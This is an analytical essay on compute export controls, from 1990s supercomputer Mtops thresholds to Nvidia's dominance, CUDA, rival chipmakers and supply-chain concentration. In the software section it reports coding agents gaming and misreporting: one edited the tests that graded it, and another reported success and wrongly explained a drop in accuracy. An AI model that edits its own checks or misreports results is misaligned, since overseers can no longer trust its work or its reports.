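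Export controls were hard to enforce on computers that buyers could expand after purchase. In March 1994, Silicon Graphics's PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A buyer could legally import a small one and fill the empty slots later. Cray's CS6400 held up to 64 processors, and users could add them while the machine was running. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they couldn't know how many processors were inside. Goodman and colleagues therefore treated the CS6400 and Silicon Graphics's Challenge series as the most powerful uncontrollable systems of mid-1995.

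The study assumed that a new model takes about two years to reach this state, the time needed for enough machines to sell and a second-hand market to form. It acknowledges that two years may be too long, since workstation makers often made 70–90% of a model's sales in that period. For some models, one year might be more accurate.

### The window in 1995

On these assumptions, U was between 4,000 and 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. D was lower, because the supercomputers that Russia, China and India had built for themselves (described in a later section) had fallen behind Western workstations, so U set the floor. Two groups of military applications lay above it. One started at about 7,000 Mtops and included developing acoustic sensors and processing some radar images. The other started at about 10,000 Mtops and included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts. A control threshold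 of 5,000 to 7,000 Mtops would therefore have covered both groups.

Many applications already needed less computing power than export controls could restrict. Nobody could stop a country from getting enough to design a nuclear weapon that would explode, and most code-breaking could run on widely available machines. Hundreds of the research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 Mtops.

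The catch-up formula for Lisp machines also gives the time left for a threshold. The need of a fixed application stays put while the floor rises by a factor of g each year, so:

**years left = ln(A/U) / ln(g)**

Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to rise from about 4,500 to 7,500 Mtops in roughly 18 months, which makes g about 1.41. At that rate, the 7,000 group would be lost in 1.3 years (0.44 / 0.34), in late 1996, and the 10,000 group in 2.3 years (0.80 / 0.34), in late 1997. The study's yearly figures rise less evenly, from 4,200 Mtops in 1995 to 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, so the 7,000 group might have lasted a few months longer.

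The government's limit of 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers was at the top of this window and was reasonable for a year or so. Goodman and colleagues asked for a review at least every twelve months. The next rise came in July 1999, by which time the floor would have been near 18,000 if it had kept growing at the same rate. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the floor from its first day. A low limit can still prompt officials to look more closely at a sale, but a determined buyer could get around it.

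If the floor had kept growing by 41% a year, it would have reached about 21,500 Mtops in February 2000, close to the limit of 20,000 set that month. By January 2002 it would have been about 41,000, but the actual limit was 190,000. Perhaps computers improved faster than the study expected. The government may also have stopped trying to keep the limit just above the floor, since President Clinton had said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls.

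By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, McLoughlin and Fergusson report. On paper, a desktop from an ordinary shop could thus do work that the government had hoped to keep from China and Russia nine years earlier. (Only on paper, because Mtops ignores memory and the speed of connections. Slightly over half of the programs in one NASA test suite had been too big for any workstation at the NASA centre that tried them, however fast its processor.)

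New applications can make export controls useful again at a higher threshold. In later lists of military needs, three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons requires 46,000 to 76,000 Mtops, and processing the signals from several lines of towed sonar requires over 120,000. A government can keep raising its threshold to control the most demanding applications of the day, but it has to give up controlling the older ones one after another.

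The computing power needed for a fixed AI application also falls quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times the computing power that anyone can get freely. If g is 1.41 and this requirement stays constant, a threshold would last between 13 and 14 years. If the requirement also falls by a factor of 3 each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the threshold would last about 3 years. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a fixed limit would restrict access to a given AI capability for much less time than it did for a given weapons calculation.

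### Clusters of ordinary machines

Goodman and colleagues foresaw how the third premise might fail altogether. If manufacturers began building fast computers from ordinary parts instead of special ones, the gap between the best controllable machine and the best uncontrollable one could become too small for any threshold to separate them.

Supercomputer makers had already begun using commodity processors. Cray's T3D used the Alpha processor from Digital's workstations, and IBM's SP2 used the same chips as IBM's own workstations. A modern processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only PCs and workstations sold well enough to earn that back. Low sales volume had ruined Symbolics, but supercomputer makers survived the same problem by using commodity processors.

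A cluster is a group of complete computers that share a job over a network. In 1995 a user could build one from ordinary workstations, standard network equipment and a free program from the internet that divided up the work. Goodman and colleagues note that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable part, and most clusters had no controllable parts.

The floor still excluded clusters, because they were much worse than supercomputers at some kinds of work. Their networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine, in both bandwidth and latency. This hardly matters for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but it matters a great deal for weather forecasting, where the processors must keep exchanging results. In one set of tests, many programs ran faster on up to 8 or 12 workstations, but few gained much from adding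 more.

Slow networks limited what clusters of workstations could do, but networks were improving. One group of researchers modelled how 256 workstations would simulate the flow of chemicals in the air over Los Angeles. In the model, a cluster with a fast network and better software beat both a 16-processor Cray and a 256-processor Intel supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of computers that export controls could not effectively restrict.

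There was also no approved way to rate a cluster in Mtops. A licensing officer could add up the processors, but the total was a poor guide to what the cluster could do. By 2001 three reviews had recommended that the government drop Mtops: one by Congress's auditors, one by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and one by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The think tank doubted that any other measure would work either. Some officials considered restricting switches, interface cards and fibre optics instead. But this equipment was fairly cheap and other countries sold most of it too, so only the most advanced proprietary connections seemed possible to control.

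Ordinary computers still could not replace every controlled machine. A computer on an aircraft or a submarine has to be small and sturdy and use little power, which rules out a room full of workstations. The fastest supercomputers also stayed far ahead of any desktop, with IBM's record machine reaching 92 teraflops in January 2005. But for work that could be split across machines, a buyer who needed more computing power than the export limit allowed could now buy several machines below the limit.

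### The auditors' objection

Members of Congress began to doubt the 1996 rules when American computers were found in weapons laboratories. Seventeen had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons centre, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it in 1997.

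Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify officials before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a third-tier country, gave officials ten days to object, and required inspectors to visit each machine afterwards. The visits could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used. China allowed none until 1998. By January 2002, about 700 inspections were overdue, some for computers no longer fast enough to need a licence.

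A senator also asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called, to examine the basis for the 1996 change. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticizes the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 7,000 Mtops were beyond control. Goodman and colleagues never estimated what it would cost to track the machines, and their thresholds were vague. For example, a range of 200 to several thousand units is too wide to show when tracking becomes too difficult. GAO also objects that the study looked only at how the United States used fast computers, although its sponsors had also asked what countries of concern could do with them, so the second premise went untested.

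On the second point, Goodman replied that the US government did not collect such data systematically and that the study had recommended that it start. At the Senate hearing, GAO's own witness, Harold Johnson, accepted that only the government could have supplied the information. On the first point, the study acknowledges that "tolerable cost" is subjective and that vendors and officials will disagree about it. The whole project also took only about three months.

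The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concludes that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It also gives GAO some support by discussing a change under which officials would judge each computer by the largest configuration it could reach, rather than the configuration sold. This would account for computers sold with room for more processors, and GAO took it as a sign that some "uncontrollable" machines could become controllable again.

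GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" means. GAO asked whether a Chinese buyer could get a comparable computer from a foreign manufacturer without restrictions, and found that it mostly couldn't, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. Commerce replied that the buyer didn't need a foreign manufacturer, because thousands of American machines were already on sale abroad, some of them second-hand and over the internet. Commerce's definition seems better for setting a threshold, since a computer is equally useful to a denied country wherever it was made.

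Reinsch told the senators that vendors had sold a few thousand computers of 5,000 to 10,000 Mtops and some hundreds above 10,000. By the study's own standard, those sales put the limit of tracking at around 7,000 Mtops in 1998, but not clearly in 1997. GAO counted 3,967 exports of computers of 2,000 Mtops or more between January 1996 and September 1997, of which only 329 were at 7,000 or above. A determined agency could probably have tracked 329 machines. GAO also asked the agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly expanded computers beyond the export limit, and they had none.

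GAO was right that the study had not proved its conclusions, and the government may have relaxed the rules a year or two earlier than it had to. But more data could hardly have justified keeping the 7,000 limit for long, given what desktops could do by 2004.

### What CoCom had that its successors lacked

The controls seem to have worked well during the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues call them effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and know of few cases in which a country of concern secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. This is unsurprising given their six factors. Supercomputers were large and cost tens of millions of dollars, and their makers sold few of them and stayed involved after the sale. The Soviet Union also had no good domestic substitute, since its best mass-produced machine was slower than the first Cray.

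McLoughlin and Fergusson treat the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology, which became clear after the bloc collapsed, as evidence that CoCom had an effect. But Soviet industry had plenty of other problems and might have fallen behind anyway. It is also hard to tell how much the shortage of computers held back Soviet weapons. Reinsch pointed out that the United States had designed its own tanks, missiles and ships on computers of less than 1,000 Mtops, and argued that software skills, manufacturing experience and test data mattered more. "Computers are not a choke point for military production," he told the senators. GAO replied that the Defense Department's own list of critical technologies included fast computers.

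CoCom's members shared a list of restricted goods, consulted often, and could block one another's exports. They also agreed on which countries threatened them, but that agreement ended with the Cold War, and CoCom broke up in 1994. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, members report certain sales to one another, but each decides for itself what to export, so one may sell what another has just refused. German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on the resale of American computers.

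Partners do not always want weaker controls, either. In 1993 Japan kept the limit low, whereas the Dutch government now objects that the MATCH Act goes too far.

The small number of suppliers did not by itself make microprocessors an effective chokepoint. In 1995 nearly all the microprocessors in fast computers came from American companies or from firms that licensed American designs. The US government still had very little control over them, because the same chips went into huge numbers of workstations and PCs, which dealers sold everywhere.

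A single AI accelerator is more like the workstation, since it is small, easy to resell and made in large numbers, while a data centre with 20,000 of them is more like the old Cray, since it is expensive, uses a lot of power and is nearly impossible to move unnoticed. Limits on the sale of individual chips are therefore likely to weaken sooner than rules for large sites, such as reporting requirements for cloud providers, at least while training a leading model still takes a large site.

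## How Nvidia's graphics processors became the standard for AI

Lisp machines and supercomputers were specialised products that lost ground to commodity hardware. Nvidia's accelerators, by contrast, grew out of commodity hardware. AI researchers adopted graphics processors that gamers were buying in shops, and Nvidia then developed them into specialised products that a few companies buy in bulk and that a government might be able to track.

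### From gaming cards to data centres

A graphics processor draws a picture by calculating the colour of each pixel. The calculation for one pixel rarely depends on the result for another, so the chip has a great many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. The same design suits neural networks because most of their computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns produces a matrix with about 17 million entries. Each entry is the sum of 4,096 products, so the whole calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. No entry depends on any other, so a chip can do these multiplications in almost any order.

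Ordinary processors are far slower at this, partly because they often have to wait for data from memory. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A paper published a year later reported solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Nvidia's graphics chips were at first awkward to program for anything but graphics, and researchers had to write other calculations as if they were drawing tasks. CUDA, the programming system that Nvidia released in 2007, let them write those calculations in a version of the C language and run them on gaming cards. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two such cards to train AlexNet, a neural network for the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from AlexNet's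 five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Other researchers soon switched to neural networks, and most of them trained on Nvidia's chips because the software already ran on them.

Engineers had been designing chips for neural networks since the late 1980s. Hooker blames the failure of these chips on the cost of custom silicon and the lack of a consumer market to pay for it. Nvidia had such a market in gamers, who were already paying for each new design, much as buyers of PCs and workstations had paid for the processors that overtook Symbolics.

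Nvidia's graphics cards were not yet a chokepoint in 2012. They cost a few hundred dollars each and dealers sold them all over the world, so they were beyond control by the standards that Goodman and colleagues applied to supercomputers. That changed as models outgrew single cards. AlexNet already needed two, because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory. In 2016 Nvidia released the P100, a data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a fast direct link to other chips, called NVLink. Its successor in 2017 added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, which makes equipment that connects servers. These changes made the hardware better for training large models, but also more expensive and harder to use outside a large site. That made it easier to control, so the chokepoint in accelerators is only about ten years old.

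Estimates of Nvidia's current share depend on what they count. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026), published the same day, says Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power. The gap probably comes from in-house chips such as Google's TPU, which add to the world's computing power but account for few chip sales.

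### Software and the people who write it

Few AI developers write CUDA code. They write in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created. PyTorch calls libraries, which call kernels, short programs that each do one operation on one type of chip. Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades writing and tuning kernels. A company that uses only PyTorch's standard operations can move to another chip once somebody has written the equivalent kernels for that chip, but a company with its own CUDA kernels has to rewrite them. Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to the adoption of its in-house chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*.

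Nvidia's rivals are trying to let PyTorch users switch to other chips. In April 2026, Google's engineers described one such system in *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), and Google and Meta released it as open source in October. Amazon has announced a similar system for its own chips. TorchTPU still needs kernels written for the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026). *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, notes that programs may run on the new chips through either system but not run fast, because PyTorch's developers have optimised it for Nvidia's hardware.

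AI agents that write code may matter more than any one framework. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the start-up Infinity, says his team used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's software for running its models working on AMD chips. Both men have something to gain from these accounts, because Nixon's company sells such work and AMD has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

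Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) provide better evidence in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*. They had Claude Code adapt ten published research projects written for Nvidia GPUs to run on TPUs. In eight projects, the adapted program either still supported the original paper's main claim or matched what the old code did on a GPU. One project gave worse results, and one never finished a run. The median project cost was $9.74 in model fees, and the median time was under two hours. Claude Code typically added about 130 lines of code. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that moving software costs $11 for every line of the program, which now looks far too high for this kind of job.

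The fees don't include the work of the people who had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, or the chip time for failed runs. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error message. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues had the agent run one of the programs on four TPU chips as well as on one. The single-chip version almost exactly matched the GPU's accuracy of 86.53%. The four-chip version ran to the end and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped to 84.89%.

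The loss of accuracy probably came from a change in the order of two steps, averaging and clipping. In training, a gradient is the correction that each batch of examples suggests for the model, and programmers often "clip" it, or shrink it if it exceeds a set size. The original program averaged over all 32 examples and then clipped. On four TPU chips, each chip clipped the gradient from its own eight examples before the program averaged the results. If the limit is 1 and the four groups give gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0, averaging first gives 1, which needs no clipping. Clipping first reduces the 4 to 1, so the average is 0.25, a quarter of the correction. When asked to explain the loss of accuracy, the agent attributed it to the TPU's number format, but the single-chip result rules that out.

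Production systems are harder to move than the projects Sun and colleagues chose, which were small enough to fit on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, says that build systems and dependencies between files remain the main obstacles to translating whole code repositories. In *AgentKernelArena* (2026), AMD researchers Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues complain that most public evidence on agents and GPU code is "a cherry-picked demo on a single kernel". Agents also cheat, and Shan and colleagues report that AMD had to stop its kernel-writing agent from editing the tests that graded it. Another AMD tool looks for code that simply prints the word "PASS". Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software start-up to Nvidia, told reporters that verification is now the biggest bottleneck and will be the next thing that protects Nvidia.

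Trained engineers used to tie customers to Nvidia nearly as strongly as the code did. Universities and companies taught CUDA, so a rival had to hire from the small pool of people who knew its chips. AMD now supplies its expertise as instructions for coding agents in a product called ROCm.ai, named after ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA. Shan and colleagues say that agents let their team of "2.5 engineers" fix bugs in AMD's software at a speed that would have been impossible three to six months earlier. They once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but now think it has a great chance under some conditions.

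One of the conditions is more chips. An agent that writes GPU code has to run it on a GPU to see whether it works, and one engineer may direct dozens of agents. AMD's developers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's do, even with about 8,000 more chips due in 2026. Agents have therefore eased AMD's shortage of engineers but worsened its shortage of test hardware, which favours the company with the most hardware.

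Export controls can do little about this weakening of CUDA. AMD publishes most of its software as open source, and many of the software's most important parts come from engineers in Shanghai, according to Shan and colleagues.

### Connections and factory capacity

The argument that CUDA no longer matters is strongest for inference, the running of finished models. Inference programs do fewer kinds of work than training programs, and inference buyers care more about price. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip company Rebellions told reporters that CUDA is "no longer a factor" in inference. Yet *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as extending further into inference. Both may be right, since Nvidia's advantage in inference has moved from individual chips to whole server racks.

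A large model no longer fits on one chip, so dozens of chips have to exchange data very quickly as they produce each word. Operators also use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers. Free software has combined these techniques on Nvidia's chips since early 2024. The first public instructions for combining them on AMD's chips appeared in January 2026, and some combinations still fail. At one setting, a model running on AMD's chips scored about 80% on a set of school mathematics problems, but it scored about 94% at every other setting.

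AMD's first full rack, Helios, connects 72 accelerators. Nvidia designs its own switches to connect accelerators, but AMD has to buy its switches from Broadcom, the only company that sells a suitable one. Signals in Helios also weaken too much in transit, so each rack needs more than 550 extra Broadcom chips to restore them. Shan and colleagues found that production was slow in July 2026. Customers who leave Nvidia for Helios therefore depend on another American company that is the sole supplier of a necessary part.

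Among the things that tie AI to Nvidia's processors, factory capacity has probably weakened least. Chip designers reserve wafers, packaging and memory well in advance, and even a rival with better software cannot sell chips unless it has secured the capacity to make them. Epoch AI found that four companies took nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2025, which suggests that little was left for anyone else. AMD is one of the four, and it was the first to ship a data-centre accelerator made with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, so Nvidia has not shut it out. But Nvidia got the memory makers to rework their newest HBM to run faster than the industry standard, while AMD dropped an extra tier of memory from its design, a change that Shan and colleagues attribute to the shortage.

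The largest buyers now use chips from several vendors. Anthropic has arrangements for chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and AMD announced that Anthropic agreed in July to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, with deployment of the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. Switching is still costly enough that AMD pays customers to do it, giving Meta and OpenAI shares as they buy its chips. Shan and colleagues estimate that these shares would be worth close to 105% of what the chips cost if the two companies buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600.

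A small company whose engineers know only CUDA can't negotiate a deal like Anthropic's, and Koh describes switching as a hassle even when a rival's hardware is cheaper or faster. An American export ban loses little of its effect if Anthropic moves from Nvidia to AMD, since both vendors are American. But a plan that relied on Nvidia alone to build a control into its chips would miss a growing share of the largest clusters.

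### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at matrix multiplication, and much of the special AI hardware of the time was built for Lisp and similar languages. GPUs later gave neural networks the advantage, which Hooker calls a fluke.

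A little arithmetic shows how the lottery can entrench the winner. Suppose that an established type of model uses a fraction u₀ of a chip's top speed, and that a new type uses a smaller fraction, u₁, because the chip does not suit it. The new model trains faster only if it needs fewer operations for the same result by a factor of more than

**u₀ / u₁**

Suppose, for illustration, that an established model runs at 40% of a chip's top speed and a new one runs at 4%. The new model has to be ten times as efficient on paper just to match the established one. Better hardware would help, but Hooker says a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Few companies will spend that much on a chip for an unproven model, and without the chip it is hard to show that the model works well.

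Capsule networks, a proposal for recognising objects from different angles, may have failed to catch on because they didn't suit the available AI hardware. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because they use unusual operations. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, suits GPUs because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, whereas the networks it replaced went through them one by one. Chip designers have since built their products around transformers, which makes it even harder for other kinds of network to compete.

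Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history to see whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Chipmakers also adapt their designs to ideas that have already proved useful, such as models with many of their connections left out. And AI agents may reduce the work needed to make an idea run well on different chips. *KForge* (2026) presents a pair of agents that write kernels for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, including an Intel card for which no comparable hand-tuned code existed.

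Still, AMD's behaviour fits the theory. Shan and colleagues call the instruction set of its newest accelerator a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the accelerator can also read Nvidia's four-bit number format. Because the architectures are nearly the same, customers who move to AMD can more easily adapt programs written for Nvidia.

A new kind of model could be a poor fit for GPUs, and signs of this already appear in inference. Many recent models consist of hundreds of small subnetworks, called experts, of which only four to ten process any one piece of text. Such a model needs less arithmetic for its size but has to move a lot of data. Fast memory and good connections therefore matter more than multiplication speed, which gave designers of unusual chips a chance to compete.

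### Rivals that left and rivals that remain

Intel tried several times to compete with Nvidia's accelerators. In 2012 it began selling Xeon Phi, which put dozens of conventional processor cores on one chip, but it gave up the line in 2018. In 2016 it bought Nervana, a start-up with a chip for neural networks. It dropped Nervana's chips early in 2020 in favour of Gaudi, from Habana Labs, an Israeli company it had just acquired for about $2 billion. Gaudi missed Intel's target of $500 million in sales for 2024, and in January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Gaudi's planned successor.

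Laboratories could keep using their Xeon Phi machines without much help because the chips ran the same kind of software as Intel's ordinary processors. Cori, a US Energy Department supercomputer with more than 9,000 of the chips, worked until 2023, five years after Intel gave up the line.

Investors valued Graphcore, a British AI chip company, at $2.8 billion in 2020. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Graphcore's 2022 sales were only $2.7 million and its pre-tax loss was $205 million. The company cut its staff by a fifth to 494, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in July 2024. Neither side disclosed the price. insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) gives an estimate of roughly $600 million, while Shilov (2024), in *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer*, cites reports of $400 million and $500 million.

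HyperAI, a Dutch cloud company, had expected Graphcore's chips to beat Nvidia's. It could not get technical support, sued Graphcore for breach of contract in March 2024, and became an Nvidia partner, according to the news site Techzine. When a chipmaker leaves the market, or even comes close to leaving, its customers can end up with the vendor they had tried to avoid.

Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, blamed a lack of money. He told reporters that Graphcore had grown to 500 people, while its rivals had tens of thousands doing the same work. Former employees told Sifted, which covers European start-ups, that the company had also made poor decisions and that the AI market had moved in a direction that didn't suit it. That last complaint suggests that Graphcore lost the kind of lottery Hooker describes.

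Groq, an American company that made an inference chip that keeps a model's weights in very fast memory on the chip itself, did far better out of its exit. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff would join Nvidia. CNBC put the deal at $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's last valuation of about $7 billion. Nvidia confirmed the licence but not the sum, and said it had not acquired the company (ITdaily's *Nvidia closes licensing agreement with Groq for 20 billion dollars*). Groq kept its name and appointed a new chief executive. It promised that GroqCloud, whose customers rent Groq's chips rather than own them, would continue without interruption (IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025)).

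About three months later, at its 2026 conference, Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPX, a chip for its inference racks that takes over part of text generation. Nvidia, the leading vendor, had bought a different architecture after changes in AI models created a use for it.

Cerebras is still independent. It makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from a whole silicon wafer, which avoids many of the slow connections between separate chips. In July 2026 AMD announced a deal to combine its accelerators with Cerebras's for very fast inference. Shan and colleagues compare the arrangement to Nvidia's with Groq. D-Matrix and Rebellions also still sell inference chips. All three companies are much smaller than Nvidia, and an alliance with a large vendor may be their best way to reach customers who want complete racks.

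These exits have removed potential competitors more than they have reduced supply. Graphcore sold so little in 2022 that its disappearance would barely have changed the number of accelerators in the world, and the factories that made its chips could make chips for other companies. The Groq deal concentrated the industry the most. Its licence is non-exclusive, so another company could in principle license the same design, but without the founder and many of the engineers, who now work for Nvidia.

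Exits can also spread knowledge. Ross had worked on Google's TPU before founding Groq, and a founder of Nervana left Intel and started a software company that helped customers train their own models. Engineers move on within months, but a machine may run for years after its vendor loses interest. A government that wanted to add a new control to Graphcore's old machines would have to ask SoftBank and would need engineers who still remember how to update them.

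## More chip designers, the same few factories

Some of Nvidia's largest customers are now among its most serious competitors. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have joined Google and Amazon in designing their own accelerators. These new designs have made customers less dependent on Nvidia, but nearly all the designs still depend on TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML.

### Why estimates of Nvidia's share run from 60% to 90%

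Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many accelerators each large designer has shipped, based on financial reports, company statements and news coverage. It adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Capacity here means the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second, so one Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory, connections and software. By this measure, Nvidia accounted for 65% of all AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, and Google for 18%.

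Most of Nvidia's apparent loss of a third of the market in four years comes from the way Epoch AI built the series. The series starts in early 2022 with Nvidia at 100% because it tracks Google only from 2023, although Google had been using TPUs for years, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024.

The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI produced in January 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because they cover all five designers from the start of 2024. Nvidia had 62% of new capacity in the first quarter of 2024 and 61% in the third quarter of 2025, and it stayed between 61% and 65% in between. Google's share rose from 13% to 20%, mostly at the expense of the smaller designers. (Amazon's numbers are the least certain. Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which raises Nvidia's share by two or three points in both quarters but leaves the trend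 flat.)

Other sources put Nvidia's share higher. 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, puts its share of the accelerator market at about 90%, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) at about 70%. Neither article defines its measure, but Epoch AI's estimates show how such a gap can arise. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia had 61% of new capacity but 77% of spending on AI chips. Excluding the chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own use, its share of spending was 87%.

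Nvidia's share of spending is higher because it charges much more for the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for about $37,000. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays its partner Broadcom about $12,000 for it. The two chips have about the same rated speed, so Google gets nearly three times as much capacity per dollar as Nvidia's customers do.

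Nvidia's chips make up about 91% of the accelerators that AI researchers name in their papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). That figure is a good guide to what people in universities use, but a poor one to what Google runs internally.

The right measure of Nvidia's share depends on the plan. Export controls apply to chip sales, so Nvidia's 87% of outside sales matters most for them. A plan to put a security feature in every accelerator would have to cover total capacity, of which Nvidia has only 60–65%.

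### Chips that customers design for themselves

Google has the largest in-house programme, now in its seventh generation. The others vary a great deal:

- Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, mostly for Anthropic. Each has about two-thirds of the speed of an H100 and costs Amazon around $4,000.
- Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, but still uses Nvidia's to train its leading models.
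- Microsoft's first chip never ran AI services on a large scale. The second came about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for changes, and now runs some of OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI has agreed with Broadcom to develop 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators and planned to deploy the first in the second half of 2026.
- Tesla disbanded the team behind its training chip, Dojo, in August 2025 and relies on Nvidia for training.

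Other companies design chips to sell to any buyer. AMD's data-centre revenue reached $6.7 billion in a recent quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, Cailian Press (财联社) reports. The same article cites a count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs, though few of those are likely to reach large volumes.

Most customers that design their own chips also need help. Google decides how a TPU computes, but Broadcom turns the design into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom also works for Meta, OpenAI, the Chinese company ByteDance and the Japanese company Fujitsu. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom and its rival Marvell have roughly 95% of this business. The US government could therefore reach most custom chips through two American companies, even if more and more customers designed their own.

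In 2026 Google started offering TPUs for sale. Customers had previously rented them in Google's cloud, and in October 2025 Anthropic committed to using up to a million. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom also planned to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. Selling TPUs matters for governance because Google knows where a rented TPU is and can disconnect its user, whereas a buyer controls the chip and may be able to resell it, as with an Nvidia chip.

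Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. The Information reports in *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* that Nvidia's smaller rivals were already winning customers, and it expects his departure to reinforce the trend. Even so, Google and Amazon remain large buyers of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

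### Counting suppliers at each stage

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares:

**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of suppliers. Ten suppliers with 10% each count as ten. If one of them has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, they count as only 1.2, because losing any of the small ones would hardly matter.

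Among accelerator designers at the end of 2025, Nvidia's 65% share adds 0.42 (0.65²) to H, and Google's 18% share adds 0.03 (0.18²). The remaining 17% adds about 0.01 if three companies split it evenly. H is therefore about 0.46, and the effective number of designers, 1/H, is about 2.2.

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours tight export controls on China. The effective number of foundries is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. TSMC's share adds 0.81 to that sum and the other 10% can add at most 0.01, so the effective number is about 1.2.

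| Stage | Largest supplier | Effective number of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, 65% | 2.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | One of three main producers | At most about 3 |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC, about 90% | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 1 |

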